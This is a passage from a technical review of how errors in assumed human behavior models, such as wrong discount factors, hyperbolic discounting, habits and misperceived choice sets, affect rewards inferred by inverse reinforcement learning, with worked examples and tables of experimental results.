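For example, neither the general theorem on wrong transition functions nor the one on transfer applies to rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Similarly, the theorem on wrong discount factors does not apply to rewards that are nonzero for only a single transition, because no two of them differ by potential shaping. Skalse and Abate add that the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal for such rewards. This is true in a deterministic environment, where the agent should reach a positive reward as fast as possible, but it can be false in a stochastic one. A route that works half the time is better than one that always works but takes four steps longer if γ = 0.8, but worse if γ = 0.9.

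A restriction on the reward that sounds strong can also be of little use. Suppose the observer knows that waiting gives 0 and taking gives 10, so only the reward for collecting is unknown. If the agent's true reward at M is 10.8, an observer who assumes γ = 0.8 infers 12.15, and a machine that uses this reward with γ = 0.9 still waits when it should take. Even within a restricted set of rewards, the Boltzmann model with a wrong transition function can rank policies correctly only if, for every reward in the set, the error changes the policy exactly as a different β would.

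## When the observed policy is slightly off

A behavior model can have the wrong discount factor or transition function, or its predictions can be a little off. Suppose a model predicts that a person with certain tastes orders tea on 70 percent of days, but a person with those tastes actually orders it on 69 percent. Is the reward inferred from their behavior still nearly right? The question matters even if the model is exactly right, because an observer must estimate the policy from a finite number of choices, and the estimate will be slightly off.

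### Perturbations and separation

In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate call a model g a δ-perturbation of f if the two models differ but, for every reward function, their policies are at most δ apart. The distance between policies can be the L2 distance between their tables of action probabilities. A model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if an observer who assumes f always infers a reward within ε of the true one, whichever δ-perturbation of f produced the behavior. (As before, the agent must not do anything that f can't explain.)

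The model f has this property if and only if it is ε/δ-separating, meaning that any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. The proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose the true reward is R₂. The observer sees g(R₂) and infers some R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂). Since g is a δ-perturbation of f, g(R₂) is within δ of f(R₂), and therefore so is f(R₁). If f is separating, R₁ and R₂ are then at most ε apart.

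Now suppose f is not separating. Then two rewards R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart, but their policies are within δ of each other. Let g swap these two policies and agree with f everywhere else. This g is a δ-perturbation of f, and an observer who watches an agent with reward R₁ infers R₂. (If the two policies are identical, there is nothing to swap, but then f could not tell R₁ from R₂ even if it were true.)

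### Why no continuous model separates

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavior model is ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, with reward error measured by STARC distance. A model is continuous if a small enough change to the reward values changes the policy arbitrarily little. The Boltzmann and MCE models are continuous. The optimality model is not, but it fails for small ε even when it is correct.

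The theorem holds because a tiny reward that distinguishes between policies is close to its own negative in L2 distance, so a continuous model assigns nearly the same policy to both. But the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1.

Suppose somebody chooses between tea and coffee every day, is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and values tea 0.01 more than coffee. They choose tea with probability 0.5025. If that probability falls by half a percentage point, to 0.4975, the observer infers that they value coffee 0.01 more than tea.

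Sampling error alone can easily cause such a shift. The observer needs about 154,000 choices to shrink the 95 percent margin of error to 0.25 percentage points, the gap between 0.5025 and even odds. Even then, the observer would find a significant preference for tea only about half the time.

### Agents who are nearly indifferent

One objection is that this person hardly cares which drink they get. Serving coffee instead of tea lowers their reward by 0.01 a day. The STARC distance is 1 only because it is measured relative to the range of possible returns, which is tiny here.

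Skalse and Abate accept part of this objection. They agree that an agent is unlikely to have a reward so close to zero and that an algorithm is unlikely to infer one. In their longer paper, they add that assumptions about the true reward could affect this result but none of their other main negative results.

However, a person may choose almost at random and still care a great deal about the outcome, for example when ticking boxes on a medical form. A Boltzmann-rational policy depends on β times the gap in value, so a person with β = 0.001 and a gap of 10 also chooses the better option with probability 0.5025. If the observer gets this person's preference backwards, the loss is 10 rather than 0.01.

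Skalse and Abate prove that it does not help to exclude near-zero rewards by requiring every reward function to have a minimum L2 norm, or by normalizing them all to the same norm, because potential shaping can raise the norm without affecting behavior. In the daily choice of drinks, adding the same number to both rewards is potential shaping. Rewards of 10.005 for tea and 9.995 for coffee have a norm of about 14.14, as do the same rewards swapped. The two reward functions still rank the drinks in opposite orders, and the probability of choosing tea is still 0.5025 under the first and 0.4975 under the second.

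### A minimum size after removing shaping

A stricter requirement would apply the minimum to what is left of a reward after removing shaping. Such a minimum does restore robustness for the Boltzmann and MCE models, provided there is also a maximum. The argument for this, given next, is this report's own and not a result from Skalse and Abate.

For any reward R, let c(R) be the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and successor redistribution. Allow only rewards for which the norm of c(R) is between two positive numbers, m and M. The allowed values of c(R) form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, which makes the set compact. The pairs of such values at a STARC distance of at least ε also form a compact set. (This uses the minimum m, since STARC distance jumps only at zero.)

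The distance between the policies of two rewards varies continuously with the pair, so it has a smallest value δ₀ on this set. δ₀ can't be zero, because two rewards with the same Boltzmann or MCE policy have the same c(R), so their STARC distance is 0. Rewards at least ε apart therefore give policies at least δ₀ apart, and the model is ε/δ-separating for every δ below δ₀.

If the rewards for tea and coffee always differ by at least 1 and β = 1, the person chooses their preferred drink at least 73 percent of the time. Behavior would have to shift by at least 46 percentage points to make an observer infer the opposite preference. After about 18 observed choices, the margin of error falls to 23 percentage points, the difference between 73 percent and even odds.

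The maximum matters as soon as there are three options. An agent with rewards of 100, 90 and 0 for tea, coffee and water orders coffee about once in 22,000 orders, while an agent with rewards of 100, 10 and 0 practically never does. The two policies are almost identical because agents with such large rewards act almost optimally, but the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 0.42.

Compactness shows that δ₀ is positive but not how large it is. For a single repeated choice under the Boltzmann model, there is a simple explicit bound:

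STARC distance ≤ ‖π₁ − π₂‖ / (2 β m p)

Here ‖π₁ − π₂‖ is the L2 distance between the policies, and p is the smallest probability that either policy gives to any action. The bound follows from the fact that gaps in log-probability are β times gaps in reward. Two log-probabilities differ by at most the difference between the probabilities divided by the smaller one, so the two values of c(R) differ by at most ‖π₁ − π₂‖ / (βp). Scaling both to length 1 divides their distance by at least m, and the STARC distance is half of the result.

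If β = 1, m = 1 and each drink makes up at least 5 percent of orders, moving one percentage point of orders from tea to coffee changes the reward by a STARC distance of at most 0.14. The bound becomes useless if m is close to zero, as it is for an indifferent person, or if p is close to zero, as it is for someone with very strong preferences.

### A bias hidden in the data

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already asked whether better models of people lead to better inferred rewards. They describe a reward by parameters θ, such as the reward for reaching a goal, and suppose that the observer picks the θ that makes the data most likely under the assumed model. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

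The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the error in the model. It is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its assumed probability. It is zero only if the true and assumed policies agree.

The first result is that a small error in the assumed model of behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters θ. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set, some possible agent has a policy arbitrarily close to the assumed one, for every θ and in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half of the largest possible value. Each action in the data set is also that agent's most likely action in the state where it was taken.

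The construction takes a data set and defines an agent that follows the assumed model except when θ has its true value. At that value, the agent has a strong added preference for the exact actions in the data set and for a tiny interval around each. Because actions are continuous, these intervals can be so narrow that the agent almost never chooses an action in them, so the KL divergence stays small.

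Their example has a single state and actions between 0 and 1. The parameter θ also runs from 0 to 1, and the reward is highest for actions near 0 if θ is near 0, and for actions near 1 if θ is near 1. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality sees one action, at 1, and infers that θ is about 1. But suppose that when θ is below 0.001, the agent gives actions in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times their Boltzmann weight. Then a θ near 0 fits the observed action much better, and the observer's estimate is wrong by nearly the whole range of θ.

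*Supervised Reward Inference*, a 2025 paper on learning rewards from examples of behavior, cites this result as showing that tiny model errors can cause almost arbitrarily large reward errors. Hong and colleagues think it is unlikely to matter in practice, because the bias targets exactly the actions that the observer saw. The data are also unrepresentative, because an action can have the highest probability density even though the agent almost never does anything close to it. The construction would fail with finitely many actions. The most likely of four actions, for example, has a probability of at least 25 percent, so inflating it would noticeably change the policy.

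### When the reward error stays small

Hong and colleagues consider their second result more important. It assumes that only one θ fits the data best under the true policy, and that both the true and the assumed policy are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected reward error then satisfies

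E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The KL divergence here is averaged over the states the agent visits and compares the policies only at the true θ. A model's errors about states the agent rarely enters, or about people with a different θ, therefore add little or nothing to it.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from a short argument that needs log-concavity only for the assumed model. The observer minimizes the average of −log π(a | s; θ), which has curvature at least c, so its value at the true θ exceeds its minimum by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. This excess also equals the KL divergence at the true θ minus the divergence at the inferred θ. Since a divergence is never negative, the excess is at most the divergence at the true θ, which gives the bound.

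Roughly, log-concavity requires that once an increase in the parameter θ has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it attractive again. If somebody prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, raising the reward for chocolate should never make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that the condition can fail even in a grid of nine cells, where going up from the center is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An observer who often sees the agent go up has two separate ranges of θ to choose from, and a small change in the data could move the best fit from one to the other.

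Strong log-concavity also excludes potential shaping, because log-probabilities stay constant under any change in θ that leaves the policy the same. It can therefore never hold for a full reward table. Hong and colleagues call their uniqueness assumption rather strong and say they made it to study misspecification separately from identifiability. Skalse and Abate object that the uniqueness assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

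These assumptions explain how Hong and colleagues can give a guarantee for a wrong discount factor when Skalse and Abate prove that none exists. If the agent uses γ₁, the observer assumes γ₂, and no reward exceeds R_max in size, the KL divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions. A similar bound covers a wrong transition function. So if the bound on θ also holds, the reward error shrinks to zero as γ₂ approaches γ₁. Skalse and Abate's proof needs unlimited shaping, which the assumptions exclude.

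However, the bound on the divergence can be very loose. For the take-or-wait agent with rewards of 10 and 12, a true γ of 0.9 and an assumed γ of 0.89, the bound is about 44. The actual divergence is about 0.0016, since the agent waits 69 percent of the time and the model predicts 66 percent.

### Experiments with simulated and human data

Hong and colleagues tested whether small model errors cause large reward errors under more natural biases. They began with three 8-by-4 grids in which 30 percent of moves went in an unintended direction. The goal gave a reward of 3, which the observer had to infer from a range of 1 to 4. A closer waypoint gave a reward of 1, and an agent that entered lava stayed there and got no reward.

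The simulated people either underestimated how often moves go wrong or discounted the future too heavily, and the observer assumed they did neither. Hong and colleagues computed the visits to each state exactly, so there was no sampling error. In all three grids, the reward error was small when the KL divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. In one grid, the reward error was more sensitive to false beliefs about how often moves go wrong, but the KL divergence also rose faster there. The KL divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

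The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game. Results from 10 data sets of 10,000 observations each showed the same pattern as in the grids.

To get human data, Hong and colleagues had 10 people play a version with a few discrete actions and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model of the player started as a near-optimal policy, and the experimenters gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As its share grew, both the model error and the reward error fell.

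These experiments are evidence that ordinary biases need not behave like the adversarial one, but they test a favorable case. Each infers a single number, with the rest of the reward known, which leaves little or no room for shaping to hide an error. The human experiment also improves the model by mixing in the correct answer, which researchers don't have when they try to build a better model of people. Their model could become more accurate on average while gaining a new error that affects the inferred reward.

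Large model errors can still be harmful. In *Human irrationality* (2021), inference lost far more accuracy when the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when the observer knew about the irrationalities.

### The same mistake on two scales

The two papers disagree partly because they measure the error in the reward differently. In the table, a person's preference for tea over coffee ranges from very weak to strong, with β = 1. In each row, the person orders tea half a percentage point less often than the Boltzmann model predicts.

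| True gap | Predicted share of tea | Observed share of tea | Inferred gap | Error in the gap | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 49.75% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.0% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.6% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.8% | 4.44 | 0.56 | 0 |

Hong and colleagues' measure gives the first row one of the smallest errors and the last row the largest. Skalse and Abate's measure instead gives the first row the largest possible error and the other rows zero error, because two options can be strictly ordered in only two ways.

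The first row satisfies the conditions of Hong and colleagues' bound. If the gap is known to be between −2 and 2, then c is about 0.105. The KL divergence is 0.00005, so the squared error can be at most 0.00095, and its actual value is 0.0004. If gaps of up to 5 are possible, c falls to about 0.007 and the limit on the squared error becomes about 16 times larger. Allowing very strong preferences therefore weakens this guarantee too, for the same reason that the compactness argument needed a maximum.

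The more useful measure depends on how the inferred reward will be used. If a machine serves drinks to one person and the gaps are in units that matter to them, an error of 0.02 is harmless. STARC distance is the better guide if the observer doesn't know the units, as in the case of the person who fills in forms almost at random. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may not vary smoothly with their parameters and suggest that future work use more robust measures of similarity.

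Statisticians have found a similar contrast in Bayesian inference. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Owhadi and colleagues in which two similar models lead to opposite conclusions, and a 2020 paper by Sprungk in which inference is stable under a different measure of distance between models.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Both negative results concern the worst case, which could be rare. Suppose the gap between two options is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1. A shift of half a percentage point can then reverse the inferred preference only if the gap is smaller than 0.02, which happens 1.6 percent of the time.

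Someone facing 100 unrelated choices of this kind would have one or two gaps that small, so some reversal is quite likely. But reversing a preference of 0.02 hardly affects a ranking of policies that also depends on 98 larger gaps. Even if all 100 frequencies shifted by half a percentage point in the most damaging directions, the STARC distance would typically be only about 0.015. The distance gets near 1 only if the noise is large compared with every gap.

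The calculation assumes a particular distribution of preferences, and its result depends on β. For someone who chooses as carelessly as β = 0.01 implies, the worst case is typical, because the same shift could reverse any gap smaller than 2, which includes about 95 percent of gaps.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Villin and colleagues give a guarantee for an expert who behaves exactly as the MCE model predicts for a reward close to the true one. A wrong noise level is one example, because it has the same effect as rescaling the reward. They bound how much worse this expert performs than an agent that fits the model perfectly, and the bound grows with the square of the mismatch between the two rewards. A reward learned from this expert transfers to new environments about as well as the expert performs, apart from the usual error due to limited data.

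This guarantee concerns performance, so it holds even when an expert is nearly indifferent, because reversing a very weak preference barely reduces performance. The guarantee still requires the bounded rewards and known features of the original analysis. It also excludes experts who never make mistakes, because the noise in an expert's behavior makes the reward identifiable.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) deals with errors in estimating the policy. Its method estimates the action probabilities, then computes the reward from their logarithms. The bound has one term for errors in the estimated values and another for errors in the log-probabilities. The second term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) and depends on how well the data cover the relevant states and actions.

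Because the bound uses logarithms, a small error in the estimated probability of a rare action can have a large effect. If an agent takes an action 0.1 percent of the time and the observer estimates 0.2 percent, the estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, but the log-probability is off by 0.69. With α = 1, this adds an error of 0.69 to the inferred reward. The bound holds only if the agent follows the MCE model.

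## Human biases: theory and experiments

Human errors are less contrived than the adversarial errors in Hong and colleagues' theorem, but they aren't purely random. People give in to temptation, overlook options, overestimate their luck and stick to habits. Skalse and Abate point out that human data differ observably from the data standard behavior models produce.

### Discounting that changes with time

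In the standard models, a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as an immediate one. Extensive research in the behavioral sciences suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward at delay t the weight

d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where k is a positive number that sets how impatient the person is.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example with k = 1 and delays in days. A person can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55 to them today, so they take the $100. If both payments come 30 days later, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so the person prefers the $110. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

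An exponential discounter never does this, because an extra day of delay always multiplies the value of a reward by γ. For the hyperbolic discounter, delaying a reward by a day halves its value if it was due now, but lowers its value by only 3 percent if it was due in 30 days. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

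### Naive and sophisticated planners

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a person considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. Each takes one step, and the person can go home instead of buying or exercising, for a reward of 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

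This person's behavior depends on how they plan. A naive planner expects to stick to the plan, so they buy the membership and then go home. A sophisticated planner foresees changing their mind, so they never buy the membership. A resolute planner keeps to the original plan and exercises. Under exponential discounting, all three would be optimal agents.

Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future, so Skalse and Abate assume that every task ends within a fixed number of steps.

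### What a hyperbolic discounter's behavior reveals

Skalse and Abate make each planner noisy by putting its action values into the Boltzmann formula. With β = 1, the naive planner buys a membership 73 percent of the time, while the sophisticated planner buys one 27 percent of the time. After buying, both exercise 27 percent of the time.

If the observer knows the type of planner and the discount function, the policy of a naive or sophisticated planner determines its action values up to one arbitrary number per state. Potential shaping leaves the same freedom in the ordinary Boltzmann model. For naive and sophisticated planners, however, the corresponding change to the reward has no simple formula, and the observer has to compute it backward from the end of the task. Skalse and Abate leave the resolute planner as an open problem, partly because its choices can depend on time as well as state.

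The table shows two rewards for the gym example that produce the same noisy naive policy.

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, as the naive planner sees it | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

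The second reward describes somebody who enjoys owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. A machine that plans with γ = 0.9 would help this person avoid the gym and help the first person get there, but the observer can't tell the two apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. For every true reward, some other reward produces the same behavior but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds for any discount factor γ other than the weight that the person gives to the next step (here 1/2), in every environment where actions can affect which non-terminal state comes next. By contrast, an ordinary Boltzmann-rational policy determines the optimal policies for the agent's own discount factor.

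An observer who knows about the bias at least keeps the true reward among the candidates. Suppose an observer instead assumes that the naive planner is an ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent with γ = 0.9, and knows that going home gives 0. From the 73 and 27 percent figures, this observer concludes that buying is worth 1 in itself and that exercise together with its discounted benefits is worth −1. Under every reward that fits, the best plan is to buy a membership and never use it. Skalse and Abate's earlier theorem covers wrong exponential discount factors, but they leave open which errors in the discount function an observer could tolerate in general.

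At first this person prefers to exercise, but later they prefer to go home, so it is also debatable which policy is right for them. Evans and colleagues infer the person's undiscounted preferences. By that standard the plan is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, and the person should exercise.

### Inferring temptation from a route

Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their character walks through a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. On one walk, the character takes the shortest route toward the cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the other, closer branch, and someone who simply wanted the cafe would have kept walking. A naive hyperbolic discounter with a moderate preference for the cafe would do what the character did. On another walk, the character reaches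 the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store, as a sophisticated planner would.

The algorithm considers many possible agents. They differ in how much they like each place, what they believe about which places are open, how strongly they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. The algorithm starts with uniform probabilities within fixed bounds and updates them according to how well each agent explains the walk. It infers from the first walk that the character either chooses very noisily or is a naive planner who slightly prefers the cafe to the donuts.

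In one test, the character went to the donut store on two walks and took the long route to the cafe on a third. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the long route only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 percent (±7 percentage points) thought the character preferred the cafe, which is not clearly different from an even split.

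Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain single walks. When 120 participants knew that the character had correct beliefs and had gone to the cafe before, they rated explanations that involved temptation highest. In another experiment, participants without this information wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer donut store was open, or a preference for one branch over the other. The algorithm and the participants agreed on the three leading types of explanation.

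These results illustrate partial identifiability, since one walk fits several combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases. The character had no true preferences, and the algorithm's inferences were compared with human judgments, so the results don't show that the algorithm finds true preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard of comparison as a priority.

### Biases that reveal more than optimal behavior

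In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated biased people because inferences about a real person's reward can't be checked against the true one. They modeled each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, which an optimal planner solves.

| Bias | How the planner differs from an optimal one |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Sometimes chooses worse actions |
| Illusion of control | Misjudges how random the outcomes are |
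| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Prospect bias | Responds less than proportionally to large rewards, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Myopia | Discounts heavily or looks only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future |

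The first experiment used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. The reward had three unknown numbers, each with four possible values, which gives 64 candidates. An observer who knew the bias and its strength watched up to 30 steps of behavior and updated the probability of each candidate. Chan and colleagues measured error by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward. It is 0 for an observer who is certain of the truth and 4.16 for one who considers all 64 candidates equally likely.

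With 30 steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer learned more from the biased planner than from an optimal one. Optimism helped most, followed by the illusion-of-control model and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The illusion-of-control model worked best at a setting where the planner underestimates its control and treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

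A planner's bias can help an observer infer its reward function. In one small grid, an optimal planner walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a second, nearer cell gives 1 or 0. A planner that looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer cell if it gives 1 but not if it gives 0, so the observer can tell the two reward functions apart.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two others. The drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knew how many. For the log loss, the observer considered four candidate values for how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed. A separate method estimated the reward weights directly, and the table compares its estimates with the true weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two weight vectors point in the same direction.

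| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Return from using the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The observer learned almost nothing from the drivers who planned 7 steps ahead, since its log loss was close to 1.386, the value for guessing among four equally likely rewards. These drivers all merged in much the same way. Drivers with shorter horizons who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. The differences in return are smaller than those in cosine similarity, and the most accurate weights did not give the highest return. The cosine similarities may also be inflated, because the estimation method started its search from the true weights.

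Chan and colleagues prove that observing a Boltzmann-rational agent can be enough to identify a reward fully even when observing an optimal agent gives no information about it, because how often the Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes depends on the size of the gaps between options. In their example, one action gives an unknown positive whole number θ and the other gives 0. The candidate rewards differ only in scale, so knowing θ doesn't change which action is best in that environment.

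Noise in an agent's choices can help an observer choose correctly in a new environment. For example, suppose an agent first chooses between a reward of θ and a penalty of 1. An optimal agent picks θ whether θ is 2 or 3, but a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks it 95 percent of the time if θ is 2 and 98 percent if θ is 3. In the new environment, the choice is between nothing and a gamble that gives θ with probability 2/7 and a penalty of 1 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if θ is 3 but not if it is 2, so an observer of the noisy agent can tell whether to take it. Skalse and Abate's theorems on transfer don't rule this out, because only one number in the reward is unknown.

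### When the observer assumes the wrong bias

All these gains require the observer to know the bias. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 whatever the true bias was. The damage from this mistake was much larger than the differences between the biases, and it could leave the observer worse off than with no data. This is possible because log loss heavily penalizes confident errors. An observer who gives the true reward a probability of 0.1 percent has a log loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for one with no data.

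In the grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer of two rewards and walks to it. The Boltzmann observer assumes this person has considered both and concludes that the farther reward can't be much larger. This mistake fits Skalse and Abate's theorem that the Boltzmann model finds the right optimal policies only if the agent's most frequent actions are the best ones. The experiment does not show how often such mistakes change the ranking of policies, because log loss counts every wrong candidate reward function as an error, even one that ranks all policies correctly.

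A rough model of the bias was often good enough. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Mistaking one form of myopia for another, such as a short planning horizon for heavy discounting, also did less harm than ignoring myopia. These results are encouraging, but the theorems don't guarantee that they will hold for other rewards and environments. The results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding that small model errors caused small reward errors, since assuming Boltzmann noise for a strongly biased person is a large model error.

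### Options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

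Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. The observer did not know the weight on lava or the reward for each time step. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a random set, and the observer used a Boltzmann model that assumed a different set. A machine then optimized the inferred reward. They measured regret as how much less true return this machine got than one whose observer knew the right set. The table gives the mean regret over 24 pairs of sets for each type of mistake.

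| Options the observer assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most mistakes did not change the machine's performance. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very large regret, the largest being 24.7.

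Those disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the observer thinks were available. For example, suppose somebody's rewards are 10 for tea, 9 for coffee and 0 for water. The cafe has run out of tea, so they choose coffee over water. An observer who thinks the choice was between tea and coffee concludes only that coffee is better than tea, which is false. An observer who assumes all three drinks were available makes the same mistake but also learns that coffee is better than water. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few.

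Negative regret means that the wrong assumption helped. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely to occur in one order as in the other. Swapping the person's set with the observer's then turns every loss into an equal gain. The wrong assumption can still hurt the observer in a particular case. Regret is also measured only against an observer who knew the right set, and even that observer may be wrong about the reward. Skalse and Abate similarly found that a wrong model can have a better guarantee than the right one when the reward only has to be approximately correct.

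The random sets don't represent any known human bias, so Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic one. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where a route has to end, even when the best route avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so had to demonstrate one that went through lava. The observer inferred that the person had rejected the safer route, and the regret was 0.67.

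Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann model applies here, although their theorems do not treat sets of options separately. If a person never considers the best option, they can't choose it most often, so the observer may infer the wrong optimal policy.

### Habits that repeat the same mistake

The Boltzmann and MCE models treat each choice as independent of earlier ones, so neither predicts that someone who keeps making a mistake will make it again. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is faster. If the observer knows that the person wants the shortest route, a standard model still predicts route B on the fifth day.

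Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but keeps whichever policy they have. Each observed action changes the probabilities an observer assigns to the policies, so after seeing the person take route A for four days, the observer expects route A again.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The task was to predict each player's next action from the actions so far. In all three kitchens, the MCE policy (which they call Boltzmann-rational) predicted no better than chance. Their model did almost as well as one that had learned to imitate other human players, although it could learn only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes. Part of the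 gap arose because most recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing. Without those actions, the MCE policy predicted better but was still the least accurate of the three.

The experiment used a known reward, so it is evidence about behavior models, not about inferred rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behavior when the reward is known can't recover the right reward from behavior either. That is too strong as a general rule, since the Boltzmann model can get the frequencies of choices wrong and still identify the best option. But the Boltzmann model fails for somebody who always takes the slower route, because the action they take most often is not their best one.

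Modeling habits would make the observer less confident about what this person wants, though the observer still would not know. Suppose the observer thinks route A and route B are equally likely to be better by 1, and assumes β = 1. If the person makes a fresh Boltzmann choice each day, four days on route A raise the probability that A is better to 98 percent. If the person made a single Boltzmann choice on the first day and has repeated it since, the probability is 73 percent after the first day and still 73 percent after 1,000 days. Offering the same choice many times and taking the majority answer therefore protects an experimenter against random slips but not against a habit.

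### Wrong noise levels in several kinds of feedback

Collecting several kinds of data can guard against a bias in one of them. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. In a stop, a supervisor interrupts the agent after too many bad moves. Each kind of feedback has its own noise model, and all four update the same probabilities over rewards.

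To test robustness, they simulated feedback that was much noisier than the observer assumed. For comparisons, the true β was 0.01 and the observer assumed 5. For demonstrations, the values were 0.1 and 10. They added random errors, which the observer did not expect, to the ratings, and made the supervisor less ready to step in than the observer thought. They then trained a policy on the inferred reward and scored it with the true one, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is close to optimal. The table shows average scores from 10 runs in two grid environments, before and after each change.

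| Feedback with the wrong noise level | Cliff grid, this type alone | Cliff grid, all four types | Sparse grid, this type alone | Sparse grid, all four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
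| All four | – | 100 → 43 | – | 100 → 50 |

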